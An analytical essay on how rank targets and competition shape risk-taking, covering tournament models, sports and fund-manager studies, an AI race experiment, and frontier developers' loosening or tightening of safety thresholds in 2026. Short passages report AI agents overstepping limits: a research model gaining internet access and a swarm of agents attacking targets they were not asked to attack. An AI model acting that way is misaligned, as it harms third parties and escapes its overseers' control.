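A firm that has to win should therefore widen the spread of its possible results, and one that only has to avoid last place should narrow it. For example, ten sales managers have a reason to gamble if their employer promotes the best of them, and a reason to play safe if it dismisses the worst.

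On average, the best of nine rivals scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Finishing first out of ten is therefore like reaching a fixed target well above the mean, and a wider spread of results makes that more likely. Against a single equal rival, the score to beat is as likely to be below the mean as above it, so the chance of winning stays at 50% however wide the spread.

If all ten firms double their standard deviations, each is back to a 10% chance of winning, and everyone's results vary twice as much as before. But a firm that wants to win has no reason to go back alone, because its standard deviation would then be half that of its rivals and its chance of winning would fall to about 2%.

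### Leaders and followers

Most contests are between unequal rivals. Suppose two firms each draw a result with a standard deviation of 1, and one starts 2 units behind. The follower wins about 8% of the time. If it doubles its standard deviation, it wins 19% of the time, and if the leader doubles its own as well, the follower wins 24% of the time. The follower therefore wants as much spread as possible and the leader wants as little as possible, because extra spread from either firm makes the lead more likely to disappear.

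The follower would even accept a lower expected performance in exchange for more variability. If doubling its standard deviation also lowered its mean by 1 unit, the follower would still win 9% of the time, slightly more than before. The leader can protect itself by taking on the same project as the follower. Their results then rise and fall together, so the gap stays at 2 and the follower cannot win.

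Economists have found the same pattern in races that go on indefinitely. Cabral's *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003) studied a race in which each player repeatedly chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance technology. He gave conditions under which the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard the risky one, which fits the idea from sport that a laggard has nothing to lose.

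*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004) models two players who can change the variance of the lead but not its mean. At every moment each player receives a payoff that depends on how far ahead or behind it is, and this payoff has a ceiling and a floor. If the players are patient, they play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

The ceiling limits how much a leader can gain, and the floor limits how much a follower can lose. Suppose a firm's market share is 1% when it is five steps behind, 5% when it is three behind and 27% when it is one behind, and its rival has the rest. A firm three steps behind that takes an even chance of gaining or losing two steps raises its average share from 5% to 14%. If the leader took the same gamble, its average share would fall from 95% to 86%. Both firms care only about their average share, so the follower gambles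 and the leader doesn't because of their positions, not their taste for risk, as with bold play in a casino.

Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead. This could make sense for equal rivals stuck in a price war, because each might prefer a gamble on dominating the market to more years of low prices.

Andrews (2016), in *Two Ways to the Top*, attributes the follower's gamble to the cost of innovating. In his model, the standard way of innovating usually works, but it costs the follower more with every step it falls behind. A "crazy" way works less often, but its cost does not depend on the gap. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy way.

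A real company that falls further behind may lose more than market share. Its lenders may refuse to renew their loans, or its best engineers may leave. If it is close to its survival point, it has a reason for caution that it would not have if its payoff had a floor.

### Trading safety for speed

Cutting back on safety tests differs from adding variance because it usually makes a company faster on average, and other people may bear the danger. The next table compares the two for a pair of firms that each start with a standard deviation of 1. In the middle column, one firm doubles its standard deviation. In the right-hand column, it instead works faster, which raises its mean by 0.5.

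| Firm's starting position | Change in chance of winning from more variance | Change in chance of winning from more speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units behind | +3.4 points | +0.4 points |
| 2 units behind | +10.7 points | +6.6 points |
| Level | 0 | +13.8 points |
| 2 units ahead | −10.7 points | +4.0 points |

More variance helps only the follower, but more speed helps every firm, so even the leader has some reason to cut safety. Speed helps most when the firms are level. A follower that is far behind gains almost nothing from skipping a few tests and would do better to gamble on an unusual design. If skipping tests adds the same danger in every position, the temptation to skip them is strongest in a close race, just as a small saving on maintenance helps an airline most when its profit is near its target.

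*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites several formal models of races to develop artificial intelligence, including one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). These models suggest that the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even when that makes harm more likely.

For example, suppose two equally fast teams compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or hasty. A hasty team always beats a careful one, but a hasty winner has a 30% chance of an accident that destroys the prize. If both teams are careful, each can expect 50. A team that is hasty against a careful rival can expect 70 and leaves the rival with nothing. If both are hasty, each can expect 35. Haste gives a team a higher expected value whatever the other team does, so both choose it, and each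 can expect 35 instead of 50.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- **The winner takes everything.** If the winner received 60 and the loser 40, a team that was hasty against a careful rival could expect only 42, less than the 50 it would get by being careful.
- **An accident is not too likely.** With two teams, being the only hasty one pays as long as the chance of an accident is below 50%. More teams make haste more tempting. With ten, a careful team can expect only 10, so being the only hasty one pays as long as the chance is below 90%.
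- **The accident harms only the winner.** Suppose it also costs every team 100. With two teams, being careful is then the better choice against a careful rival (50 against 40), and being hasty is the better choice against a hasty one (5 against −30). Each team's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With ten teams, haste is again the better choice even if all the others are careful (40 against 10).

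The last case gives some reason for hope when there are few rivals, because two teams that trust each other can both stay careful without anyone forcing them to. But if one team even suspects the other of rushing, both can end up rushing.

### Weightlifters and quiz champions

Sporting contests are useful for studying these effects because competitors know their rank and researchers can observe their choices. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt at each counts towards the final score. Lifters announce a weight before each attempt. A heavier weight is riskier because it adds more to the score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more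 likely.

Lifters took the least risk when they were in first place. The weights they announced rose as their rank fell to sixth, then declined, and below seventeenth place differed little from the leader's. A lifter in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same lifter would in first, which is about half the usual increase between attempts. That estimate comes from the statistical methods Genakos and Pagliero trusted most. Simpler methods gave about 0.9 kg.

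The largest differences between neighbouring ranks were from first to second place and from third to fourth. Medals stop at third place, so this is good evidence that lifters were responding to the prizes.

In the variance models, a competitor far behind the leader takes risks, but weightlifters near the bottom took no more risk than the leader. They may have had no gamble big enough to catch up. A lifter can always ask for a much heavier bar but has almost no chance of lifting it, so the extra risk adds very little to the chance of a medal.

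A lifter was also at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the likely reason, since leaders have a strong incentive to try hard. A leader who takes less risk may therefore still fail more often than a researcher would expect from the weight alone.

*The Liability of Leading*, Boyle and Shapira's study of the *Jeopardy!* Tournament of Champions, concludes that leaders tend to take excessive risks to stay in front. HuffPost (2011) reported the details, which come from 55 games between 1990 and 2001. Contestants did not have to win their game to reach the semi-finals, because four places went to the highest-scoring losers. A loser with $8,000 had an 80% chance of getting one of these places, and a loser with $9,300 was almost certain to. Contestants knew these figures, but more than half of the leaders bet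 to win on the final question, and 56% of those were eliminated.

In one game in 2001, the leader had $7,800 and her nearest rival had $7,000. She bet $6,201, which would have taken her to $14,001, one dollar more than her rival could reach by betting everything. He bet $1,000, enough to reach $8,000. Both answered wrongly, and he won with $6,000 to her $1,599. If she had bet only the $200 she needed to reach $8,000, she would have won.

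Her bet was right for a rank target, because a correct answer would have guaranteed first place, but poor for the fixed target of $8,000. However, first place also guaranteed a semi-final place, so a leader with less than $8,000 who was confident of the answer had some reason to bet heavily.

The leaders who already had $9,300 or more are a clearer case. HuffPost reported that 43% of them bet something, although, as Boyle pointed out, betting could only reduce their chances of qualifying. This figure includes some harmless bets, because a leader with $12,000 could lose $1,000 and still have more than $9,300.

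The value of rank in each study helps reconcile the two. Weightlifters win medals for their rank, and they took more risk where a better rank would bring a better prize. Many quiz leaders didn't need first place, but some of them took risks to keep it anyway. If company managers do the same, a market leader might gamble to stay first even when it could be just as profitable in second place.

### Rivals inside and outside the firm

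A weightlifter can see the rivals on a scoreboard, but a manager may have several groups of rivals to choose from. *Disentangling Risk and Change* (Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno, 2014) compared how two such groups affected the managers of 3,225 American mutual funds between 1980 and 2006. One group was similar funds run by the same firm, and the other was similar funds run by other firms. The study measured how far each fund was above or below each group's average, so the target was set by rivals but was not strictly a rank.

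Their data also let them separate risk from change. They measured risk by how much a fund's returns varied and how strongly those returns moved with the market. They measured change by how much of its portfolio the fund traded, how concentrated its holdings were, and what sales fees it charged. A manager can replace half the shares in a fund with others that are no riskier, but many earlier studies had treated any large change as a risk.

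Funds that did worse than others in the same firm took more risk afterwards, by all three measures. Funds that did worse than outside rivals made more changes, by all three measures. Doing worse than outside rivals also seemed to predict higher total risk, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how funds compared with others in the same firm.

Kacperczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to what managers stand to lose. When a fund trails the market, the firm treats it as a problem to solve, but a manager who trails colleagues in the same firm may lose a bonus or a job. One manager told the researchers that what mattered was "whether you are better or worse than other guys in the firm". In support of this explanation, the link between an internal shortfall and risk was stronger during recessions, when it is harder to find another job. By some measures, it was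 also stronger when more of the firm's other funds were in the same city or had the same investment objective.

A taste for risk might also have led managers into weak positions. To test this, the researchers looked at 206 mergers between fund firms, which changed the colleagues a manager was competing with. The mergers tended to improve a fund's standing inside its firm, and risk then fell compared with firms that had not merged. The mergers did not affect the amount of change. This is stronger evidence than the main comparison, though a merger can alter a manager's job security and instructions as well as rank.

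The effects are probably small. In the raw data, the correlations between performance relative to colleagues and later changes in risk are slightly positive, at 0.02 or less. The negative relationship appears only after adjusting for other factors, especially the month. Adjusting for the month is reasonable because a turbulent market makes every fund's returns more variable at once.

The study also doesn't support the idea that firms gamble whenever they fall behind a competitor. It fits better with the finding that Japanese shipbuilders' performance relative to rivals had no significant effect on their expansion. A company worried about risk taking might learn more from how it ranks its own staff than from its position in the market. This may be less true of chief executives, who have no close colleagues to compare themselves with and whose next job may depend on how their company does against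 its rivals.

### An experimental race to develop AI

The fund managers were choosing between investments, but Fernández Domingos and Han directly tested the choice between speed and safety. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each person to play a company in a technological race.

The rules were as follows:

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
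2. Each player earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average.
4. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie share the prize.
5. A winner, or a player who ties, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

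The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Players could see each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk.

The payoffs for players who make the same move every round show how the maximum risk affects the incentives. They are average points earned in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
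|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is better against either kind of rival. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival is better, as in the example of two teams that both suffer from an accident. Players who vary their moves can do even better. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step, and it earns about 99 points on average even when the maximum risk is 90%.

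Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose it.

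The researchers added the 10% group later, after people did not behave as the original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than the other groups. But the groups took part at different times, and 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between groups were no longer significant.

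The other findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.9, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. The researchers had preregistered a type of model that allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe than others. In that type of model, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

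The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Trailing players were significantly more likely to choose Unsafe in only one of the two full versions of the main analysis, and only when both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those in front were more likely than those behind to choose it again. This may be partly because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets in front.

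These results are only suggestive. The researchers looked for them after their main predictions had failed. A player's moves also depend on the whole history of the race, so the analysis cannot isolate the effect of the rival's last move. Copying the rival may have little to do with a fear of losing, since it was often the best way to earn money when the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one.

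Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. When the model's players strongly favoured whatever earned most, it predicted that Unsafe moves would almost disappear at a maximum risk of 90%, but they observed 56.4%. The model fitted the data best when earnings had a weak influence and chance played a large part. It can therefore describe the results but adds little evidence about why people behaved as they did.

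The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, so choosing Unsafe was closer to gambling with one's own money than to neglecting the safety of others. People might be more careful if the setback fell on a stranger, or less careful because the loss would not be theirs. Researchers could test this by taking the setback from a third person's earnings. They could also give some players a head start at random and have a computer choose the rival's moves at random, to test whether trailing or facing an unsafe rival causes people to take more risk.

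## Release and safety thresholds of AI developers

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish rules on when a model is too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. They also compete to have the best model. Players in the experimental AI race were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and managers at these companies may feel similar pressure to relax a safety rule when a rival gets ahead. The companies' published rules and their decisions in 2026 allow a rough check of this.

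### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes something an AI model can do, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon. A risk threshold describes a likelihood and severity of harm, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that the AI companies that had set thresholds had based them on capabilities. None appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Regulators in other industries did have such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, the annual risk of death that a plant poses to an individual member of the public is unacceptable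 above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A risk threshold directly limits what people care about, the risk of harm, but somebody has to estimate that risk. Suppose 20 people a year would seriously try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. If each has a 1% chance of getting past the model's safeguards and then a 5% chance of success, the chance of an attack is about 1% a year. To meet a limit of 0.1%, the developer would have to make its safeguards ten times harder to get past. But nobody knows how many people would try. If the true number is 2, the model already meets the limit, and if it is 200, the chance of an attack is almost 10% a year.

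For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They also expected that fixing a risk threshold in advance would make it harder for managers to persuade themselves that whatever risk they face is acceptable, but would give them a reason to produce low risk estimates.

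Developers still rely mainly on capability thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out four. They concern help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the organisations that depend on them, and the automation of research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for the dangerous capabilities it tracks, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

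Anthropic also does its own risk assessment, but it states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low", and severe and pervasive unknown misalignment as "very unlikely". One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000, so this wording leaves managers far more discretion than the aviation limit does.

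### Two ways to fall short

A cap on the probability of severe harm is a shortfall criterion, closely related to Roy's safety-first rule. Let *h* be the harm a model does and *H* the most harm its developer will tolerate. If the result of a release is *x* = −*h* and the target is −*H*, then a cap of *p* on the probability of intolerable harm is the rule

P(*x* < −*H*) ≤ *p*.

Roy's investor minimises this probability. A developer with a cap only has to keep it at *p* or below and can then pursue other goals, as farmers do under Roumasset's lexicographic rule.

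Like other measures that ignore the size of a miss, the cap doesn't distinguish damage slightly over the limit from damage far over it. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage. One model has a 0.9 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 billion in damage, and another has the same chance of causing $2 trillion. Both meet the cap, although the expected damage is $1.8 million for the first and $1.8 billion for the second. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold can combine several pairs of likelihood and severity. Adding a cap of 1 in a million on the chance of damage above $1 trillion would rule out the second model.

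A developer with a rank target can also fall short by releasing its model after a rival's. Safety work that delays release makes severe harm less likely but releasing after the rival more likely. Suppose a finished model has a 4% chance of causing severe harm, and every four weeks of safety work halves that chance. A rival will release a similar model in about eight weeks, with a standard deviation of four weeks.

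| Weeks of safety work before release | Chance of severe harm | Chance that the rival is first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | 16% |
| 8 | 1% | 50% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 84% |

With a cap of 0.5%, the developer has to work for 12 weeks and has an 84% chance of coming second. Raising the cap to 1% shortens the work to eight weeks and lowers that chance to 50%. A manager who thinks of risk as missing the target could see the looser cap as the safer choice.

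### What the frameworks say about rivals

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It could loosen its rules in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". However, a footnote dating from 2024 said that the company might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. The promise was therefore not quite a constraint in the sense used here, because a careless rival could give Anthropic grounds to relax it.

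Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The company attributed the change to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. It had also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies that would become industry standards or laws, but this had only partly happened.

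Anthropic's underlying argument, set out in the July version, is that the risk to society depends on all developers together. It wrote that if one developer paused while the others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It now distinguishes the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures alone.

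Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its rivals. The first two in the table apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it has committed to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
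| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' safeguards, and delay as needed |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover the case where a careless rival is level with Anthropic or ahead of it. Anthropic has said only that it would strongly consider a pause in that case. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risk that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, must both approve the risk report.

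OpenAI wrote in a clause added to its framework in April 2025 that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

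OpenAI has since published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union. It said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording may change.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless all developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

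All three companies have therefore allowed for rivals' conduct in writing, but in different ways. OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has released something dangerous, and OpenAI must then announce the change. Anthropic had a similar exception until February 2026, when it dropped the underlying promise, although it said no rival had yet created the situation it feared. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with admitting this openly and in advance, but still thought it had broken promises that people had relied on.

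### Pauses and releases in 2026

The table lists the main decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made, or reportedly considered, during the year.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated or reported reason | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | The company's mission | Ahead by several months |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training | Part of a wider review of its safety rules | Behind Anthropic in revenue |
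| 19 September | Anthropic reportedly considers releasing a new model | To counter OpenAI's momentum | Losing ground in some measures of business use, ahead in revenue |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Gaining ground, behind in revenue |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It fell short in alignment tests | Gaining ground, behind in revenue |
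| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | No reason given for the timing | A close race |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | Better security and alignment | A close race |

The dates for Mythos come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog article. It quotes a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic was holding back a model in the same months that it loosened its written policy. A change in a company's policy can therefore be a poor guide to what it does next.

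The September report is a Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The model soon accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's annualised revenue was still much higher, at over $65 billion by the end of July compared with over $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's managers could therefore have judged the company to be behind or ahead, depending on which figure they used.

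A week earlier, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three days after the report, though Reuters had not named the model under discussion. One Reuters source said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. The episode suggests that a rival's success affected the timing of a release, but it doesn't show that Anthropic lowered a threshold.

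In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the September pause and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said had not met its standards in alignment tests. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of those tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI may have fixed what was wrong with the shelved model, but it has not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra faced the same standard.

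Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, while smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had also put off the general release of some models until it could detect misuse better, but it had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

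The delay was probably real, and Anthropic probably decided on it well before the essay that made it news. In October, the company told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, in a filing where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, so outsiders cannot check how long the delay was.

### Will a developer that trails loosen its threshold?

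These decisions bear on an argument that competition will wear safety thresholds down:

1. Developers take their target from their rivals.
2. They see missing this target as the main risk.
3. Delay makes missing it more likely.
4. The harm from a looser threshold falls largely on other people.
5. A developer that trails will therefore loosen its threshold.

Developers watch their rivals. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy of leading others towards safer practices works better if it is the leading company, though it still works to some extent from behind. Reuters' sources described a possible release as a response to one competitor. But the companies also have targets that they could reach from second place. Anthropic projected revenue of about $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, and some of its discussions in September were about how soon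 it could become more profitable.

None of the researchers cited in earlier sections measured aspiration levels inside an AI developer. The claim that these companies have rank targets is inferred from statements and actions that their managers chose to make public. To test it, a researcher would need internal plans and budgets, bonus criteria, and a record of what managers expected each rival to release and when.

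The evidence does not show that AI developers see falling behind competitors as their main risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives most attention to AI systems escaping human control and people misusing them. Anthropic has told investors that falling behind is one of its risks, and Tech Trenches quotes the company's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But a stock market filing has to list many risks and does not show which one worries managers most.

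The argument does not depend on such a strong claim. In the Polish experiment with share prices, a higher target made people choose the riskier company but did not make them think it was safer. Managers at an AI developer could likewise see the danger to the public clearly and accept more of it because they need to catch up.

There is better evidence that delay makes a developer fall behind its rivals. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How far a developer falls behind depends partly on what else it does, since research that continues during a pause can recover some of the lost time. A developer does not fall behind if every rival accepts the same delay.

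It is also plausible that most of the harm would fall on people outside the developer. Most victims of a biological attack, for example, would have no connection to it. In the incident that Amodei cited in September, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets they had not been asked to attack. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but outsiders bore some of it.

In the earlier example, loosening the cap from 0.5% to 1% raised the developer's chance of being first by 34 percentage points. If being first is worth $1 billion, the looser cap is worth about $340 million to the developer. Suppose severe harm would cost $100 billion, of which the developer would pay $10 billion. The extra half a percentage point of risk then adds $500 million to the total expected cost, of which the developer bears only $50 million. The developer gains from the looser cap even though the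 added expected harm exceeds that gain.

The conclusion needs a correction because saving time helps most when a race is close, as in the earlier example of two firms. With the same standard deviation of four weeks, cutting four weeks of safety work raises the chance of being first by 34 percentage points for a developer that is level or four weeks behind, but by only 2 points for one that is 12 weeks behind. By this argument, developers would loosen their thresholds because the race is close, rather than simply because they are last. Leading US developers have described their race as close, so this incentive would apply to them.

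The record of 2026 gives the prediction only weak support. Anthropic considered a release when a rival was gaining on it, and OpenAI shelved a model when its position was improving and it could more easily wait. But OpenAI gave up a planned release even though it earned much less than Anthropic, and Anthropic loosened its policy in February, when by its own account it led by several months. Two companies and fewer than ten decisions are far too few to separate the effect of competitive position from everything else that changed that year.

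### Other reasons to change a threshold

Anthropic's explanation is that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. Suppose models already on the market create a 3% chance of a catastrophe, and a careful developer's new model would raise this to 3.2%. Total risk would exceed a 1% cap whether or not the developer released the model. If releasing it also allowed the developer to lower the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points, through safety research and influence on rivals, release would be the safer choice.

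This reasoning is valid but easy to abuse, because the developer has to estimate its own good influence. It can also fail when many companies use it. If ten developers in turn each add 0.2 percentage points and their expected good influence does not appear, the total risk rises from 3% to 5%, although each developer added little to the existing risk. NASA loosened its limit on seal damage in a similar way, using each new level of damage as the basis for accepting the next. Anthropic has partly allowed for this by promising to report when its models pose a high risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

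A rank target and a sincere concern for total risk often lead to the same decision, since both give a developer a reason to go ahead after a careless rival has released a model. They lead to different decisions when every rival is careful. A company that cared only about being first would then see its best chance to overtake, whereas Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals and to delay if it has to. This supports Anthropic's explanation that it is concerned about total risk, although the promise applies only when there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and nobody has yet seen the company keep it under pressure.

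Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a short pause in one country would not be enough. He argues that making the risk very small will probably require many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China. He still wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious about an international agreement. If he is right, a lead of a few months would do less for safety than Anthropic's argument assumes.

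Companies also change thresholds because they learn more about their models. In 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model reached a certain level of autonomy, because it had concluded that this level was not dangerous enough to need them. In July 2026 it narrowed its threshold for automated research to exclude AI tools that only keep progress from slowing down, however much they contribute. A technical explanation doesn't show whether a change like this is an honest correction or a convenient one, since a company would give one in either case.

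In November, Anthropic told investors in an amended stock market filing that it had met the automated research threshold, based on the progress it expected. A company that had narrowed the threshold to avoid crossing it would probably not have announced this four months later. Shortly before the filing, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

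Both the presence and the absence of regulation affect developers' safety policies. Anthropic gave the lack of federal rules as a reason for loosening its policy, while OpenAI wrote a new framework because California and the European Union required one. A company that expects strict laws soon may also tighten its own rules early to influence those laws. Anthropic announced its delay in the same essay in which Amodei proposed legislation.

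Reputation could also explain some of the caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the delay came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from people concerned with AI safety. Caution can also help a developer compete for staff. Amodei has written that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that other companies became more interested in those practices once candidates told them this was why they had chosen Anthropic.

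A delay may not even displease investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. But according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Companies in the lead can also loosen their thresholds, as Anthropic did in February. That change is consistent with the company's remark that it was preparing for a situation that had not yet arisen. A leader that expects to lose its lead has a reason to remove an inconvenient promise early, when doing so looks less like a reaction to falling behind. A survey of policy changes limited to companies already behind would miss such cases.

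### Remedies

Each remedy works on a different step of the argument, so a remedy can fail because it addresses a step that was not causing the problem.

**Thresholds set by outsiders** can delay a developer without putting it behind its competitors, because a regulator can make them all wait, say, four weeks. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk society should accept. Amodei wants the law to let regulators block the training or release of models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He has also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

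Foreign competition limits this remedy. US companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if each delayed progress by the full 90 days. The delay would probably be shorter, because developers could keep using older models for the same research. Still, a long series of waits would eventually require an agreement with China.

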